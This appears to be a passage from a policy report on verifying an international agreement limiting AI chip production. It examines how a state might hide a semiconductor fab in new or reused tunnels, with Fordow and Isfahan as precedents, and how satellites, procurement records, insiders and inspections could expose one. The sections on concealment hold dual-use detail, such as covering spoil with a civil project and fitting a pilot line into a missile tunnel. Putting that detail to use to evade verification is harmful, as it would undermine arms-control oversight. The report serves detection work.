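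Analysts who had only the images misread the early digging, though their reading was sensible given that the images showed two entrances and a heap of rock. In *Qom Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Site in Iran*, Brannan judged in September 2009 that the site had begun as one of many military tunnels in Iran, and that the country's atomic energy organisation had chosen it for enrichment some time after March 2005. In *Satellite Imagery Narrows Qom Enrichment Facility Construction Start Date*, Brannan (2009) then dated the start of the enrichment plant using a January 2006 image that showed no change at the site and a June 2007 image that showed it busy.

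Iran gave a similar account. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes a letter of 28 October 2009 in which Iran said it had prepared "contingency centers" in case of attack, had given one to its atomic energy organisation in the second half of 2007, and had begun building the enrichment plant only then. Earlier that month, however, Global Issues' *New Doubt Cast on U.S. Claim Qom Plant is Illicit* (2009) had reported an Iranian assertion that work started only in 2008.

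Commercial images soon cast doubt on the later date too. In *New Satellite Image Further Narrows Fordow Construction Start Date*, Brannan pointed out that the materials on site in June 2007 meant work had started at least several weeks earlier. But the images could not disprove the main claim, that Iran had converted a tunnel dug for something else.

Iran also pointed to the size of Fordow's cascades, the connected groups in which centrifuges work. Cascades at Natanz had 164 machines each, while Fordow's plan implied about 190. Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility* cites a diplomatic source who said Iranian officials told of changing the number to fit the existing tunnel, which they offered as proof that the tunnel had not been designed for enrichment.

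The archive that Israel seized in 2018 undermined that defence. In documents that Israeli officials date to before about 2004, Albright and colleagues found several cascade layouts drawn for this tunnel complex, including one with about 168 machines per cascade. They call Iran's claim of reuse false. It is true only in that the atomic energy organisation took over the site from the military some time after 2003. The archive shows that Iran planned the tunnels for enrichment from the beginning, though it does not cover the years after the handover.

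### What the images contributed at Fordow

Western agencies assumed that Iran would build a second enrichment plant after Natanz was exposed in 2002, so they were already looking for one. TIME's *CIA Knew About Iran's Secret Nuclear Plant Long Before Disclosure* reports that the anti-aircraft battery drew the CIA's attention to the mountain at Fordow in 2006. Satellites then revealed extensive excavation, but Deccan Herald's *Why Iran confessed to secret nuke site* describes Fordow as only one of several suspect sites at that stage.

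The images did not establish Fordow's purpose. According to Albright and colleagues, the allies called it an "enigma site" because they could not agree on what it was for. A security consultant told TIME that some analysts feared it was a decoy meant to distract them from a plant elsewhere. The consultant said information from infiltrated Iranian computers helped remove those doubts. Leon Panetta, then the CIA's director, confirmed that the agency had run covert operations to learn more but did not describe them.

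An official at the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009) claimed that the United States had information about the plant's purpose "from the very beginning". That is hard to reconcile with the reported disagreement among analysts. The U.S. government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* says that evidence accumulated in early 2009 gave it high confidence. The earlier information was probably only suggestive, and the official may have described it with hindsight.

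The same official said Washington waited to expose the site until it was clearly for centrifuges, because a facility at an early stage of construction "could have multiple uses". Fox News reports that equipment was moved in during the months before the disclosure. The decisive evidence therefore came from the fit-out rather than the excavation.

IAEA inspectors entered the plant on 26 October 2009 and found mounting pads, pipes and cables for 16 cascades, but no centrifuges. The plant also matched the detailed design information that several governments had given the agency. Satellites could not have supplied most of that detail. The Los Angeles Times' *Diplomacy in the lead on Iran nuclear issue* notes that images of the site showed entrances and vents but little of the layout below.

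Fordow stayed ambiguous for about seven years after the first construction in 2002, and for about three years after the CIA noticed the battery. A fab on the central schedule would need roughly two and a half years for preparation and digging and perhaps two more for fit-out. If analysts noticed it in the first year and then took about three years to identify it, as they did at Fordow, they would finish shortly before it was ready. If they noticed it two years later, it could already be making chips by the time they identified it.

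### How many ordinary digs there are in China

Western agencies had several suspect sites to watch in Iran, but an analyst looking at China would have to pick out one fab among a vast amount of legitimate tunnelling. The figures below are round estimates for recent years, not official totals, and any of them could be wrong by half.

| Type of work | New each year | Assumed size | Rock in place | Equivalent in reference fabs |
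|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road tunnels | 2,500 km | 80 m² cross-section | 200 million m³ | About 290 |
| Railway tunnels | 1,000 km | 100 m² cross-section | 100 million m³ | About 140 |
| Metro lines underground | 600 km | Two tubes of 30 m² each | 36 million m³ | About 50 |
| Underground hydropower stations | 30 | 1 million m³ each | 30 million m³ | About 40 |
| Large underground mines | 50 | 0.5 million m³ each | 25 million m³ | About 35 |

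On these assumptions, China each year digs out enough rock for about 560 reference fabs. Even if the true total were half as large, one fab's 0.7 million m³ would be less than 0.4% of it.

Most tunnels are much smaller than the fab, so the number of large digs matters more than the total volume. Suppose 150 road and railway tunnels a year displace at least 0.5 million m³ each, as do the 30 power stations and 50 mines, and each project takes four years to dig. About 920 large digs would then be under way at any time. Another 80 for military bases and underground storage would bring the total to about 1,000.

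Underground hydropower stations are the hardest to tell apart from a fab. Many are pumped-storage plants, which pump water uphill when electricity is cheap and release it through turbines later. Like a fab, they need wide, tall halls in good rock, often with two or more side by side. A missile base would produce similar spoil but would not normally need such halls.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule combines this base rate with evidence from a particular site. The analyst starts with the odds that a randomly chosen dig is the fab, then multiplies them by a likelihood ratio for each clue, which is the chance of seeing the clue at a fab divided by the chance of seeing it at an ordinary dig.

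If the state is certainly building one fab alongside 1,000 ordinary large digs, the starting odds that a given site is the fab are 1 to 1,000. If there is only a 10% chance that the state is building a fab, the odds are about 1 to 10,000. The percentages for each clue are illustrative, and each assumes that the site has already shown the clues above it.

| Clue | Chance at a fab | Chance at an ordinary dig | Likelihood ratio | Odds if a fab certainly exists | Odds if there is a 10% chance of one |
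|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | | | | 1 to 1,000 | 1 to 10,000 |
| Tunnel leads nowhere else | 100% | 40% | 2.5 | 1 to 400 | 1 to 4,000 |
| Guarded perimeter | 50% | 10% | 5 | 1 to 80 | 1 to 800 |
| Absent from public project lists | 80% | 80% | 1 | 1 to 80 | 1 to 800 |
| Power, cooling and exhaust equipment suited to a fab | 80% | 2% | 40 | 1 to 2 | 1 to 20 |
| Chip-making tools traced to the site, or a credible insider | 20% | 0.1% | 200 | 100 to 1 | 10 to 1 |

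If a site is known to be guarded, the fact that it is also unlisted adds little evidence, because guarded sites are mostly military and armies do not list their bases. Suppose that only 5% of all large digs are unlisted. An analyst who overlooked this connection would use a ratio of 80% to 5%, or 16, and raise the odds from 1:80 to 1:5. The probability would appear to be 17% when it was really just over 1%.

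Filtering by the first three clues reduces the 1,000 ordinary digs to 32 secretive ones, which inspectors could plausibly visit over several years. But the fab has only a 40% chance of passing all three, because the state might leave it unguarded or disguise it as a listed project. An agency that watched only the sites that pass would probably miss the fab.

The utilities change the odds far more than the earlier clues, but they appear late. Even after seeing them, an analyst who began with a 10% chance that any fab existed would see only about a 5% chance that this site is one. A credible insider or tools traced to the site would raise that to 91%.

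The same evidence would justify more confidence in a smaller country, where there are fewer large digs to consider. If only 20 were under way and one was certainly a fab, the odds after the first three clues would be 1 to 1.6, a probability of 38%. This helps explain how Fordow could become a leading suspect before anyone outside knew what was in it, and why the same approach would be harder in China.

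### Digging behind a civil project

A state could avoid much of this suspicion by digging the fab under cover of a real civil project, which would explain the trucks, explosives, workers' camps and heaps of rock. The builders could dig a side tunnel from the declared works to the fab's halls, so no new portal would be visible from above.

The cover project would have to be much larger than the fab to hide the fab's spoil. A 10 km railway tunnel with a cross-section of 100 m² should displace 1 million m³ of rock. The fab would add 0.7 million m³, raising the total to 1.7 million m³, and an analyst with good images could detect the excess. Even with good images, an estimate of the rock in place can be off by about 20% because the swell factor is uncertain. To keep the fab's spoil within that margin, the declared project would need to displace at least 3.5 million m³, as much as 35 km of the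 same tunnel.

Even then, the extra rock might stand out locally. Crews on a long tunnel usually dig from several entrances, each with its own spoil heap. An analyst could compare each heap with the length of tunnel dug from that entrance, so the builders would have to spread the fab's spoil along the route.

The type of rock can also reveal a hidden dig. If a declared tunnel runs entirely through limestone but its spoil heap contains granite, some of the rock came from elsewhere. Near Behjatabad in Iran, differences in the colour of the spoil were visible from orbit. The test fails if the fab and the tunnel are in the same kind of rock, and a careful builder could choose such a site.

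Each kind of cover also has to produce something that works:

| Declared project | What it would explain | What would not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Road or railway tunnel | Spoil, blasting, trucks and large portals | No exit on the far side, no connecting track or road, or digging that continues after opening |
| Pumped-storage station | Wide halls, shafts, a large power connection and water pipes | No upper reservoir, or no turbines on order |
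| Mine | Years of digging and a permanent flow of rock | No ore leaving, or rock from a place with no known deposit |
| Underground storage | Wide halls and few visible products | Far more power, cooling and fresh air than the stored goods need |

These mismatches are most useful for detecting a fake project. If a state built a real pumped-storage station and added four halls, the site would have both reservoirs and working turbines. An analyst would then have to rely on excess spoil, an overly long construction schedule, or the fab's exhaust and supplies of gases and chemicals. The disguise would require the state to build a second large project and share the secret with that project's contractors.

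An innocent project can also look suspicious. Railway tunnels stall when money runs out, mines close before they produce, and bad rock can make a spoil heap larger than planned. A missing tunnel exit therefore justifies asking the state for an explanation, but not accusing it.

### How long the ambiguity could last

Someone would probably notice a dig this large. Western agencies noticed Fordow, which displaced about an eighth as much rock as the reference fab. American satellites photographed Kumchang-ri a decade before the visit, and outside analysts found the Behjatabad site within a year of the first clearing. States that had accepted limits on their own chips would also have a strong motive to search for cheating, as Western agencies did after Natanz.

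An agency that notices the dig should also ask the state about it quickly, without waiting for proof that the site is a fab. A civil project should have plans, contractors and a customer. If the state's answer did not match the images, the agency would give the site higher priority.

There is an equally serious case that a site's purpose could stay ambiguous for a long time. Even at Fordow, agencies already looking for an enrichment plant needed three years to identify it after noticing the mountain. At Kumchang-ri, suspicions based on dams, wiring and the builders' previous work still led to the wrong conclusion. China has far more large civil projects than Iran or North Korea, so it could answer questions with genuine documents from an actual tunnel project.

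Governments may also choose to wait, because a public accusation would reveal that someone is watching and could expose a source. If the accusation proves wrong, the next one will be harder to make. The White House delayed going public about Fordow partly to build a stronger case. But a fab is small enough to fit out in a couple of years, so a government that waits for certainty might not act until the fab is producing chips.

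The second argument is stronger for China, at least while the only evidence comes from the digging. Noticing a mountain adds it to a list that could contain hundreds of others. The first argument is more convincing for a country with few large tunnels, or for a site that the state refuses to explain. Both arguments rest on sites that someone eventually found.

### Procurement and people

Purchases can reveal what is being built inside a mountain. At Natanz, analysts had combined satellite images with procurement information for about a year before the plant was publicly revealed, according to a 2002 report quoted by Arms Control Wonk (2006). A fab requires many more specialised purchases, including tools, vacuum pumps, filters and very pure chemicals. If some of these went to a company that had no declared fab, investigators could follow the deliveries. This method would be much less useful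 in a state that made its own tools.

People involved in a project can reveal a site's purpose when images cannot. The U.S. government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* says that only the most senior officials of Iran's atomic energy organisation knew about Fordow, but Western agencies still learned that crews were installing centrifuge infrastructure. The miners who dug a fab might believe they were building a power station, but the engineers who later installed its cleanroom would know its real purpose.

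Baker and colleagues count whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence among their six main layers of verification. They write about large-scale computing, but the strengths and weaknesses they describe would apply to a fab too. Whistleblower programmes are relatively simple, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. Interviews fail if staff can lie without being detected. A state can gather intelligence on its own, but other members may be unable to check it. The United States, Britain and France dealt with this problem at Fordow by briefing the IAEA, whose inspectors then confirmed the design.

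### A right to inspect on demand

The purpose of some sites stays uncertain indefinitely without access to them. The Institute for Science and International Security (2018) warned in its study of Kangsong, a suspected North Korean enrichment plant, that public debate about undeclared sites is "fraught with uncertainty" unless the state declares them or inspectors can enter.

Several AI proposals include inspections but barely cover half-built caverns. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues would look for existing AI chips using challenge inspections, which members can demand at a suspect site, along with supply-chain tracking, power monitoring, whistleblowers and state intelligence. For new chips, it relies mainly on the concentration of the supply chain. Most proposals leave out fab inspections, although Baker's nuclear study suggested them for suspect sites.

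The way the agreement is governed could also prevent an inspection. Scher and colleagues would put the United States and China in charge of its executive council. If the suspicious mountain were in China, an inspection that required the council's consent might never happen. Either each major member or a technical body that could act without the suspect's approval would need the right to demand an inspection.

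Baker and colleagues note that members could treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of a violation, as in nuclear non-proliferation. But members should not rely on this too heavily. North Korea at first demanded a huge payment for entry to the site at Kumchang-ri, which turned out to be empty. States also have other reasons to keep foreigners out of a mountain, particularly if it contains missiles. An agreement could reduce this problem by letting the host cover sensitive equipment, as long as inspectors could still measure every hall.

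The timing of such a visit determines what it could prove. During the digging, inspectors would see only bare rock. If every tunnel were 6 m wide, they could rule out a conventional fab, much as the team at Kumchang-ri ruled out a reactor. If they found several wide, tall halls, a fab would remain possible, and they would have to compare the halls with the declared design and return later. During fit-out, the stacked levels of a cleanroom would be very hard to explain as anything else.

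Inspectors would therefore need the right to return, which the United States secured at Kumchang-ri, and they would need to arrive quickly. Nine months passed there between the New York Times story and the first visit. During fit-out, that could be long enough for a state to finish a production line or remove the equipment that would identify it.

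## Whether existing military tunnels could be reused

A state that already has large tunnels could skip much of the excavation. Reusing them would leave less spoil, require fewer blasts and shorten the two years or more that crews would need to dig the reference fab. How much it would save depends on how closely the existing space matches a fab's needs, which five measures can test:

- Hall width: at least 18 m, as in the Swiss chip factory, and preferably 25 m.
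- Clear height: 21 m for the four stacked levels, or perhaps 15 m if a designer can compress them.
- Continuous floor: 23,000 m², in halls close enough together for wafers to travel between them through clean passages.
- Portal size: at least 4.4 m wide and 5.2 m high for a scanner's shipping container.
- Room for utilities: routes for 40 MW of power, 230 m³ of fresh air a second and up to 4,500 m³ of water a day.

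A builder can widen a portal or lay a bigger power cable without moving much rock. A hall that is too narrow or too low is a more serious problem, because crews have to cut back the rock along its whole length.

### How military spaces compare

The missile tunnels at Jilantai pass only the portal test. Each has about a fifth of the reference fab's floor area, and 8 m is a reasonable guess at the height. Five side by side would have enough floor area, but the Federation of American Scientists found only two, towards opposite ends of a training area 140 km long. A square building with three taller structures stands beside the wide section of each tunnel. These structures may provide surface access or climate control, so a builder might be able to reuse some ventilation.

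Aircraft hangars are usually larger. Yugoslavia built one of the biggest at Željava, on what is now the border between Croatia and Bosnia. Proto Thema, a Greek news outlet, reports that the galleries are 15 to 16 m wide and 8 to 12 m high, and that the tunnels total about 3,500 m, including utility rooms. If the three main aircraft galleries make up 1,250 m of that, as other descriptions suggest, their floor area is about 19,000 m², more than four fifths of the reference cleanroom. The base also had its own power plant and air conditioning. But the galleries are only about half as high as a fab needs, and Proto Thema describes armoured doors 20 m wide and 4 m high. A scanner container on an ordinary trailer is 4.2 m high, so it would need a lower trailer to fit through. Other accounts give taller doors and wider galleries, but many seem to be copied from one another.

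China's best-known underground hangar, at Datangshan near Beijing, is now part of an aviation museum. According to Avia Magazine's *China Aviation Museum*, the tunnel is 586 m long. If it were as wide as a Željava gallery, it would have about 9,000 m² of floor space.

Submarine pens have the unusual advantage of unlimited cooling water. The Soviet base at Balaklava in Crimea, which dates from 1954 to 1961, has an underground channel that curves for 500 m between two openings on the bay, according to Subterranea Britannica's *Balaklava Soviet Submarine Base*. Soviet diesel submarines of that period were only 6 to 7 m wide, so the channel did not need to be as wide as a fab hall. Much of the floor is also under water, so a builder would have to dam both ends and drain the channel, or deck it over and lose height.

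Command bunkers can be taller than hangars because they hold whole buildings. The American bunker inside Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, has three main chambers, each roughly 14 m wide, 18 m high and 180 m long. Together they have about a third of the floor area a reference fab needs. Many other command bunkers are probably just corridors and small rooms.

Among existing military tunnels, halls built for reactors come closest to suiting a fab. At Project 816, China's abandoned plutonium plant, the reactor hall is much taller than a fab. iChongqing's *One Mysterious Nuclear Military Plant in Chongqing, Hidden for Half Century* gives the power hall's length as 100 m. If this is the generator hall that a site manager compared to half a football pitch, it would be about 36 m wide, although both figures are rough. The site also has a 3 km water diversion tunnel and lies close to the Wu River, so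 its planners had already solved much of the cooling problem. However, its caverns are much smaller on average than a fab hall, and tourists visit the site, so closing it would attract attention.

| Space | Width | Height | Floor | Portal | Utilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference fab's needs | 18 m or more | 21 m | 23,000 m² | 4.4 × 5.2 m | 40 MW, with air and water to match |
| Jilantai missile tunnel | 13 m, with 75 m at 20 m | About 8 m, assumed | 5,100 m² | 6 × 6 m | Probably small |
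| Željava hangar | 15 to 16 m | 8 to 12 m | About 19,000 m² | 20 × 4 m | Own power and air conditioning |
| Balaklava submarine base | Unpublished | Unpublished | 500 m channel, mostly water | By sea | Seawater for cooling |
| Cheyenne Mountain | About 14 m | About 18 m | About 7,500 m² | Blast doors may be too small | Own generators and water |
| Project 816 | More than 20 m, perhaps 36 m | 80 m in the reactor hall | About 3,600 m² in the generator hall | Nearly 7 m wide, 12 to 13 m high | River water |

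None of these spaces could hold the reference fab in its current form. Floor areas estimated from satellite imagery imply very wide tunnels at two North Korean air bases. These might be wide enough, but there is no published height for either.

### What enlarging a tunnel would save

A state with four parallel tunnels like those at Jilantai could widen a 230 m stretch of each into a fab hall. A tunnel 13 m wide and 8 m high has a cross-section of 104 m². A hall 25 m wide with walls 21 m high has a cross-section of 611 m², including the roof arch. Crews would have to remove the other 507 m² along the 230 m stretch, or about 117,000 m³ of rock per hall. Digging the same hall from scratch removes 140,000 m³, so the existing tunnel reduces excavation by only 17%.

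The saving is small because the tunnel is about half as wide as the hall and less than a third as high. Larger military spaces would save more:

| Starting space | Rock removed per hall | For four halls | Share of digging afresh |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solid rock | 140,000 m³ | 562,000 m³ | 100% |
| Missile tunnel, 13 × 8 m | 117,000 m³ | 466,000 m³ | 83% |
| Željava gallery, 15.5 × 10 m | 105,000 m³ | 419,000 m³ | 75% |
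| Command chamber, 14 × 18 m | 82,000 m³ | 330,000 m³ | 59% |

Narrower halls would lower the total only slightly. Widening missile tunnels to 18 m instead of 25 m would bring it to about 0.41 million m³, but the state would need six suitable tunnels instead of four.

Reuse also avoids digging new access tunnels, if the old ones are in the right places. Enlarging four missile tunnels would then require excavating 0.47 million m³, compared with 0.68 million m³ for a new site. The volume of loose spoil would drop from about 1 million m³ to 0.7 million m³, which is still a very large heap.

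Reusing an existing tunnel would reduce digging time more than it reduces the amount of rock to dig, because the tunnel can serve as part of the top heading, the slowest stage of digging a hall. About 75,000 m³ of the top headings would remain to be dug, which would take 150 days at 500 m³ a day. The benches below would take another 260 days at 1,500 m³ a day. The total would be 410 days, compared with about 850 for a new site, including its access tunnels. The number of blasts would fall from about 1,600 to 690.

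This is optimistic, because crews would first have to strip out any concrete lining and then support a roof twice as wide. The hall floor would also be 18 m below the old tunnel floor, so trucks would need a ramp about 130 m long. The Swiss Air Force has expanded one of its aircraft caverns, at Meiringen, for larger fighters, according to Wikipedia's *Underground hangar*, but this doesn't show that a military could make a cavern's cross-section six times larger.

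Few sites are likely to have four tunnels with the right spacing. The old tunnels' centre lines would have to be at least 38 to 51 m apart to leave safe pillars between the widened halls. The tunnels would also have to be close enough together for wafers to move between them, but a military planner might have spread them out so that one bomb could not hit two. If the Jilantai tunnels are covered trenches, crews could not raise the roofs from inside and would have to uncover the tunnels, which satellites could see.

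### Factories and servers in tunnels

Britain put a wartime factory into existing tunnels with hardly any new digging. After bombs damaged its Ilford plant in 1940, the electronics maker Plessey moved into unfinished tunnels on the London Underground's Central Line. ianVisits' *70th anniversary of an aircraft factory hidden in a tube tunnel* (2012) reports that the conversion took 16 months, cost £500,000 and provided 300,000 square feet (28,000 m²) of floor. Up to 4,000 people worked there, making aircraft wiring, radios and parts for codebreaking machines.

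The 28,000 m² floor area is larger than the reference cleanroom's, but its shape would be useless for a modern fab. Subterranea Britannica's *Leytonstone Gants Hill Underground Factory* describes five miles (8 km) of twin tunnel, so the floor averages just 1.7 m wide in each tunnel. A former inspector recalls on the ianVisits page that machines stood along one wall and a small railway ran along the other, and that the passage to the parallel tunnel was so low she had to duck.

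Even this conversion needed work on the surface. The builders added two shafts for goods, with brick towers above them, and piled soil from other excavations around one shallow station to protect it from bombs. Some of this could blend into a city. A reader whose father worked at the factory recalls people entering the tunnel through an ordinary house without anyone remarking on it. This is a family memory from wartime, but it suggests that a tunnel under a town can have entrances that satellites would miss.

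A newer example is the data centre that the Chinese internet company Tencent has partly built inside a hill in Guizhou province. Tencent dug new tunnels rather than converting old ones. Deng's *Tencent builds giant bomb shelter in remote Chinese province Guizhou* describes five newly bored entrances, each about 15 m high and divided into two floors. The tunnels have more than 30,000 m² of floor but are far from self-contained. Xinhua's *China turns ancient caves into big data treasury* (2023) gives the whole site as 470,000 m² and puts only a sixth of its 300,000 servers underground.

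Halls like Tencent's would suit a fab better than most military tunnels. At 15 m, they are nearly twice as high as the missile tunnels and might hold a compressed version of the fab's four levels. They also already have cooling and a large power supply, both of which have an innocent explanation. A verifier concerned about reuse should therefore track civil caverns as well as military ones.

### Reactivated tunnels in Iran

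Two tunnel complexes in Iran show how little a verifier may learn when a state reuses a site without much digging.

The older complex beside Pickaxe Mountain dates from 2007. According to Albright and Burkhard, it lay dormant for more than a decade before Iran began slowly reactivating it around 2020. Iran added movable roadblocks and guard buildings at the entrances, and extended the upper entrance with a set of alcoves. The Institute for Science and International Security suggests the alcoves could house utilities for the main tunnel, among other uses. An image from 10 August 2025 shows crews placing thick concrete slabs over the entrances and alcoves.

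Albright and colleagues then used frequent images to date the closure of the lower entrance almost to the day. The entrance was apparently accessible until mid-August, a dump truck stood outside on 29 August, and dirt blocked the portal by 30 August. The images did not show why it was closed. Iran may have been protecting enriched uranium or equipment inside, and it has never told the IAEA what the complex is for. The complex's dimensions are unpublished, so the fit test can confirm or exclude few possible uses.

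The tunnels at Isfahan (Esfahan) are a stronger warning because inspectors once had access to them. Iran said it began building them in September 2004 to store nuclear material, but the Institute for Science and International Security assessed that the complex "appears too big to be only for storage" (quoted in Kerr 2006, *Tunnels at Iran's UCF*). A US State Department official was unconcerned because the IAEA was monitoring the site.

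On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit the next day, but Israel began its bombing campaign that morning. Albright and colleagues judge that Iran was secretly building the plant inside the old tunnels, and diplomats told Reuters they believe this too. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know the plant's exact location or whether it contained nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Dawn reports that Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, could not say whether it was "simply an empty hall".

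Satellites still showed regular vehicle traffic around an entrance to the tunnels, where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, according to Cyprus Mail's *IAEA report says Iran must allow inspections, points at Isfahan* (2026). The traffic could have been connected with the uranium, the plant or repairs. The IAEA (2026) told Iran on 18 February that it was essential to inspect the plant as soon as possible, but by November Iran had not let inspectors in.

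The plant's location is unconfirmed, and a senior diplomat told Reuters that it was unknown. If the plant is in the tunnels, Iran chose a place that outsiders had watched for 20 years, and the public learned of the plant from Iran's declaration rather than from satellite images. A chip factory would be harder to add to existing tunnels this way because it needs taller halls and larger utilities.

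### Renewed work at Third Front sites

From the 1960s, China moved much of its military industry into remote inland valleys and mountains under a programme known as the Third Front, which included Project 816. Some of the programme's nuclear sites in Sichuan province are now growing again. The Jerusalem Post, citing a February 2026 New York Times investigation, describes sustained investment since about 2019 at two of them, Zitong and Pingtong. Zitong has new bunkers and a complex dense with pipes. At Pingtong, where experts suspect that China makes plutonium cores for warheads, builders have refurbished the main structure. The Serbian magazine Vreme adds that it has new vents and heat diffusers.

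This is weaker evidence of reuse than it may appear. The New York Times article *Deep in China’s Mountains, a Nuclear Revival Takes Shape* says that Pingtong and Zitong kept operating after many other Third Front nuclear sites closed or shrank in the 1980s. The visible work is also mostly above ground. RBC-Ukraine's *China quietly expands its nuclear arsenal* relays a CNN analysis of another site, Zone 906, which has tunnels in the mountains behind three layers of fencing, but it does not establish that those are older tunnels being reused.

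The Sichuan sites are more useful as examples of what refitting looks like. New vents, cooling equipment and pipework at an old military plant would also be among the signs of a fab. Analysts who see these additions at Pingtong can readily explain them as nuclear work, so an old weapons site would make good cover for a fab.

In October 2022, Ukraine's military said that Russia had restored the submarine passage and ventilation at Balaklava and had started building nearby, according to Navy Recognition's *Russian Navy renovates base in Crimea to hide submarines from Ukrainian missiles*. The Jamestown Foundation's *Russian Military Moves to Revive Secret Soviet Submarine Base* later described media reports that work to revive the base was still in progress. Both accounts depend on wartime claims, but a disused base with sound tunnels would be an obvious choice for restoration.

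### A pilot line in an unaltered tunnel

A state could avoid enlarging the tunnels by building a smaller factory. In one of the Jilantai tunnels, a cleanroom 9 m wide could run along the 275 m narrow section, beside a 4 m aisle for deliveries and pipes. It would have about 2,500 m² of floor, close to the 2,700 m² at the Swiss chip factory. The wide section could hold the power equipment, chillers and air treatment. Within a height of 8 m, a designer might fit 3 m for pumps and pipes, 3 m for the cleanroom and 2 m for fans and filters.

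At 20 m² per tool, that cleanroom would hold about 120 tools. With a tenth of TSMC's output per square metre and the same chip size and failure rate as before, it would make roughly 45,000 processors a year.

There are good reasons to doubt it would work so well. A tunnel this low has no room for the four levels usually built for an EUV scanner, so the plant would probably have to use older lithography machines. It might also have too few tools to make advanced processors. Even the Swiss company, which makes simpler chips and could choose the dimensions of its site, dug a hall 18 m high.

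Packaging and testing come after the wafer is finished, so the state could put them in another tunnel or an ordinary building.

An unaltered missile tunnel could therefore most plausibly house a research line or a small plant for less advanced chips. A taller space would allow a better design at a similar size, and the generator hall at Project 816 might be tall enough.

### What would still be visible

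The table compares a new site with the two kinds of reuse. Utilities for the pilot line are in proportion to its cleanroom area.

| | New halls | Four enlarged missile tunnels | Pilot line in one unaltered tunnel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleanroom | 23,000 m² | 23,000 m² | About 2,500 m² |
| Loose spoil | About 1 million m³ | 0.7 million m³ | Almost none |
| Digging time | 2.3 years | 1.1 years or more | Almost none |
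| Blasts | About 1,600 | About 690 | Few or none |
| Power | 40 MW | 40 MW | About 4 MW |
| Fresh air | 230 m³ a second | 230 m³ a second | About 25 m³ a second |

Enlarging existing military tunnels would still produce most of the signs of a new excavation. But an analyst might misread them, because a military site already has roads, guards and an old spoil heap, where crews could also dump the new rock.

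The pilot line would leave much less evidence of construction. Fresh air could enter through one end of the tunnel and leave through the other at less than 1 m a second, so the line might need no new shafts. Even if it used as much concrete for its size as Intel's Fab 42, it would need about 10,000 m³, or seven mixer loads a day for six months. An army could order that much to refurbish the tunnel for its own use.

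The best remaining clue would be a change in how the site operates. A missile tunnel probably uses less than 1 MW, so a new 4 MW supply and matching cooling equipment would stand out. Evaporative coolers would use about 150 m³ of water a day. The operators would have to move the missile launchers out and bring in specialised gases, chemicals and a large workforce of engineers. A reused tunnel could also have busy, newly hardened roads like those CSIS saw at Pickaxe Mountain. Such roads without an earlier digging phase would be worth investigating.

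None of these changes identifies a fab, and a state could install the equipment gradually. Procurement records and insiders would therefore matter even more than they do for a new excavation.

### How a list of known tunnels would help

A verifier can look for small changes only at places it already knows about, and old records can help identify those places. In *Possible ICBM Modernization Underway at Sundian*, LaFoy and Eveleth laid a declassified American map over modern satellite images of a valley in central China where the military once kept missiles in caves. Using the map, they found old launch sites where new construction had begun. Crews had cleared vegetation at four sites in the summer of 2017, and by the winter of 2018 each had a covering building 50 to 60 m long. All four had new spoil heaps, and three had concrete plants.

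The buildings hid the work, so although LaFoy and Eveleth thought new missile silos were the best explanation, they could not rule out modernised tunnels, conversion to storage or decoys. They knew from their list where to look and what had been there before, but not what the new work was for.

A list of known tunnels also makes monitoring affordable. To map Jilantai, the Federation of American Scientists spotted new structures in free Sentinel-2 images, then examined them in sharp commercial images, which were too expensive for searching large areas. A verifier could do the same at every listed tunnel. For each one, it would need the number and size of the portals, the original use, an elevation model of the surroundings, and records of normal traffic, power supply and heat. It could then use the fit test to set priorities, getting frequent sharp images of the sites with the tallest and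 widest halls and checking narrow tunnels occasionally.

An agreement could improve the list by requiring members to declare every underground hall larger than, for example, 15 m wide and 15 m high. Most missile tunnels would fall below that limit, so a state could comply without revealing where it keeps its missiles. Inspectors would measure the declared halls once and return if the ground surface changed. The rule would miss a pilot line in a low tunnel, but the reference fab needs a larger hall. To hide it in an undeclared tunnel, a state would first have to enlarge the tunnel, which would leave spoil as evidence.

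No list of existing military tunnels would be complete. A Chinese submarine cave existed for nearly three decades before commercial satellites let the public see it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Elusive Chinese Submarine Cave*. Intelligence agencies have longer lists than the public does, but they may be reluctant to share them with an international inspectorate. China also reportedly has thousands of kilometres of missile tunnels, and even a good list of entrances would not show a verifier how the space behind them is divided.
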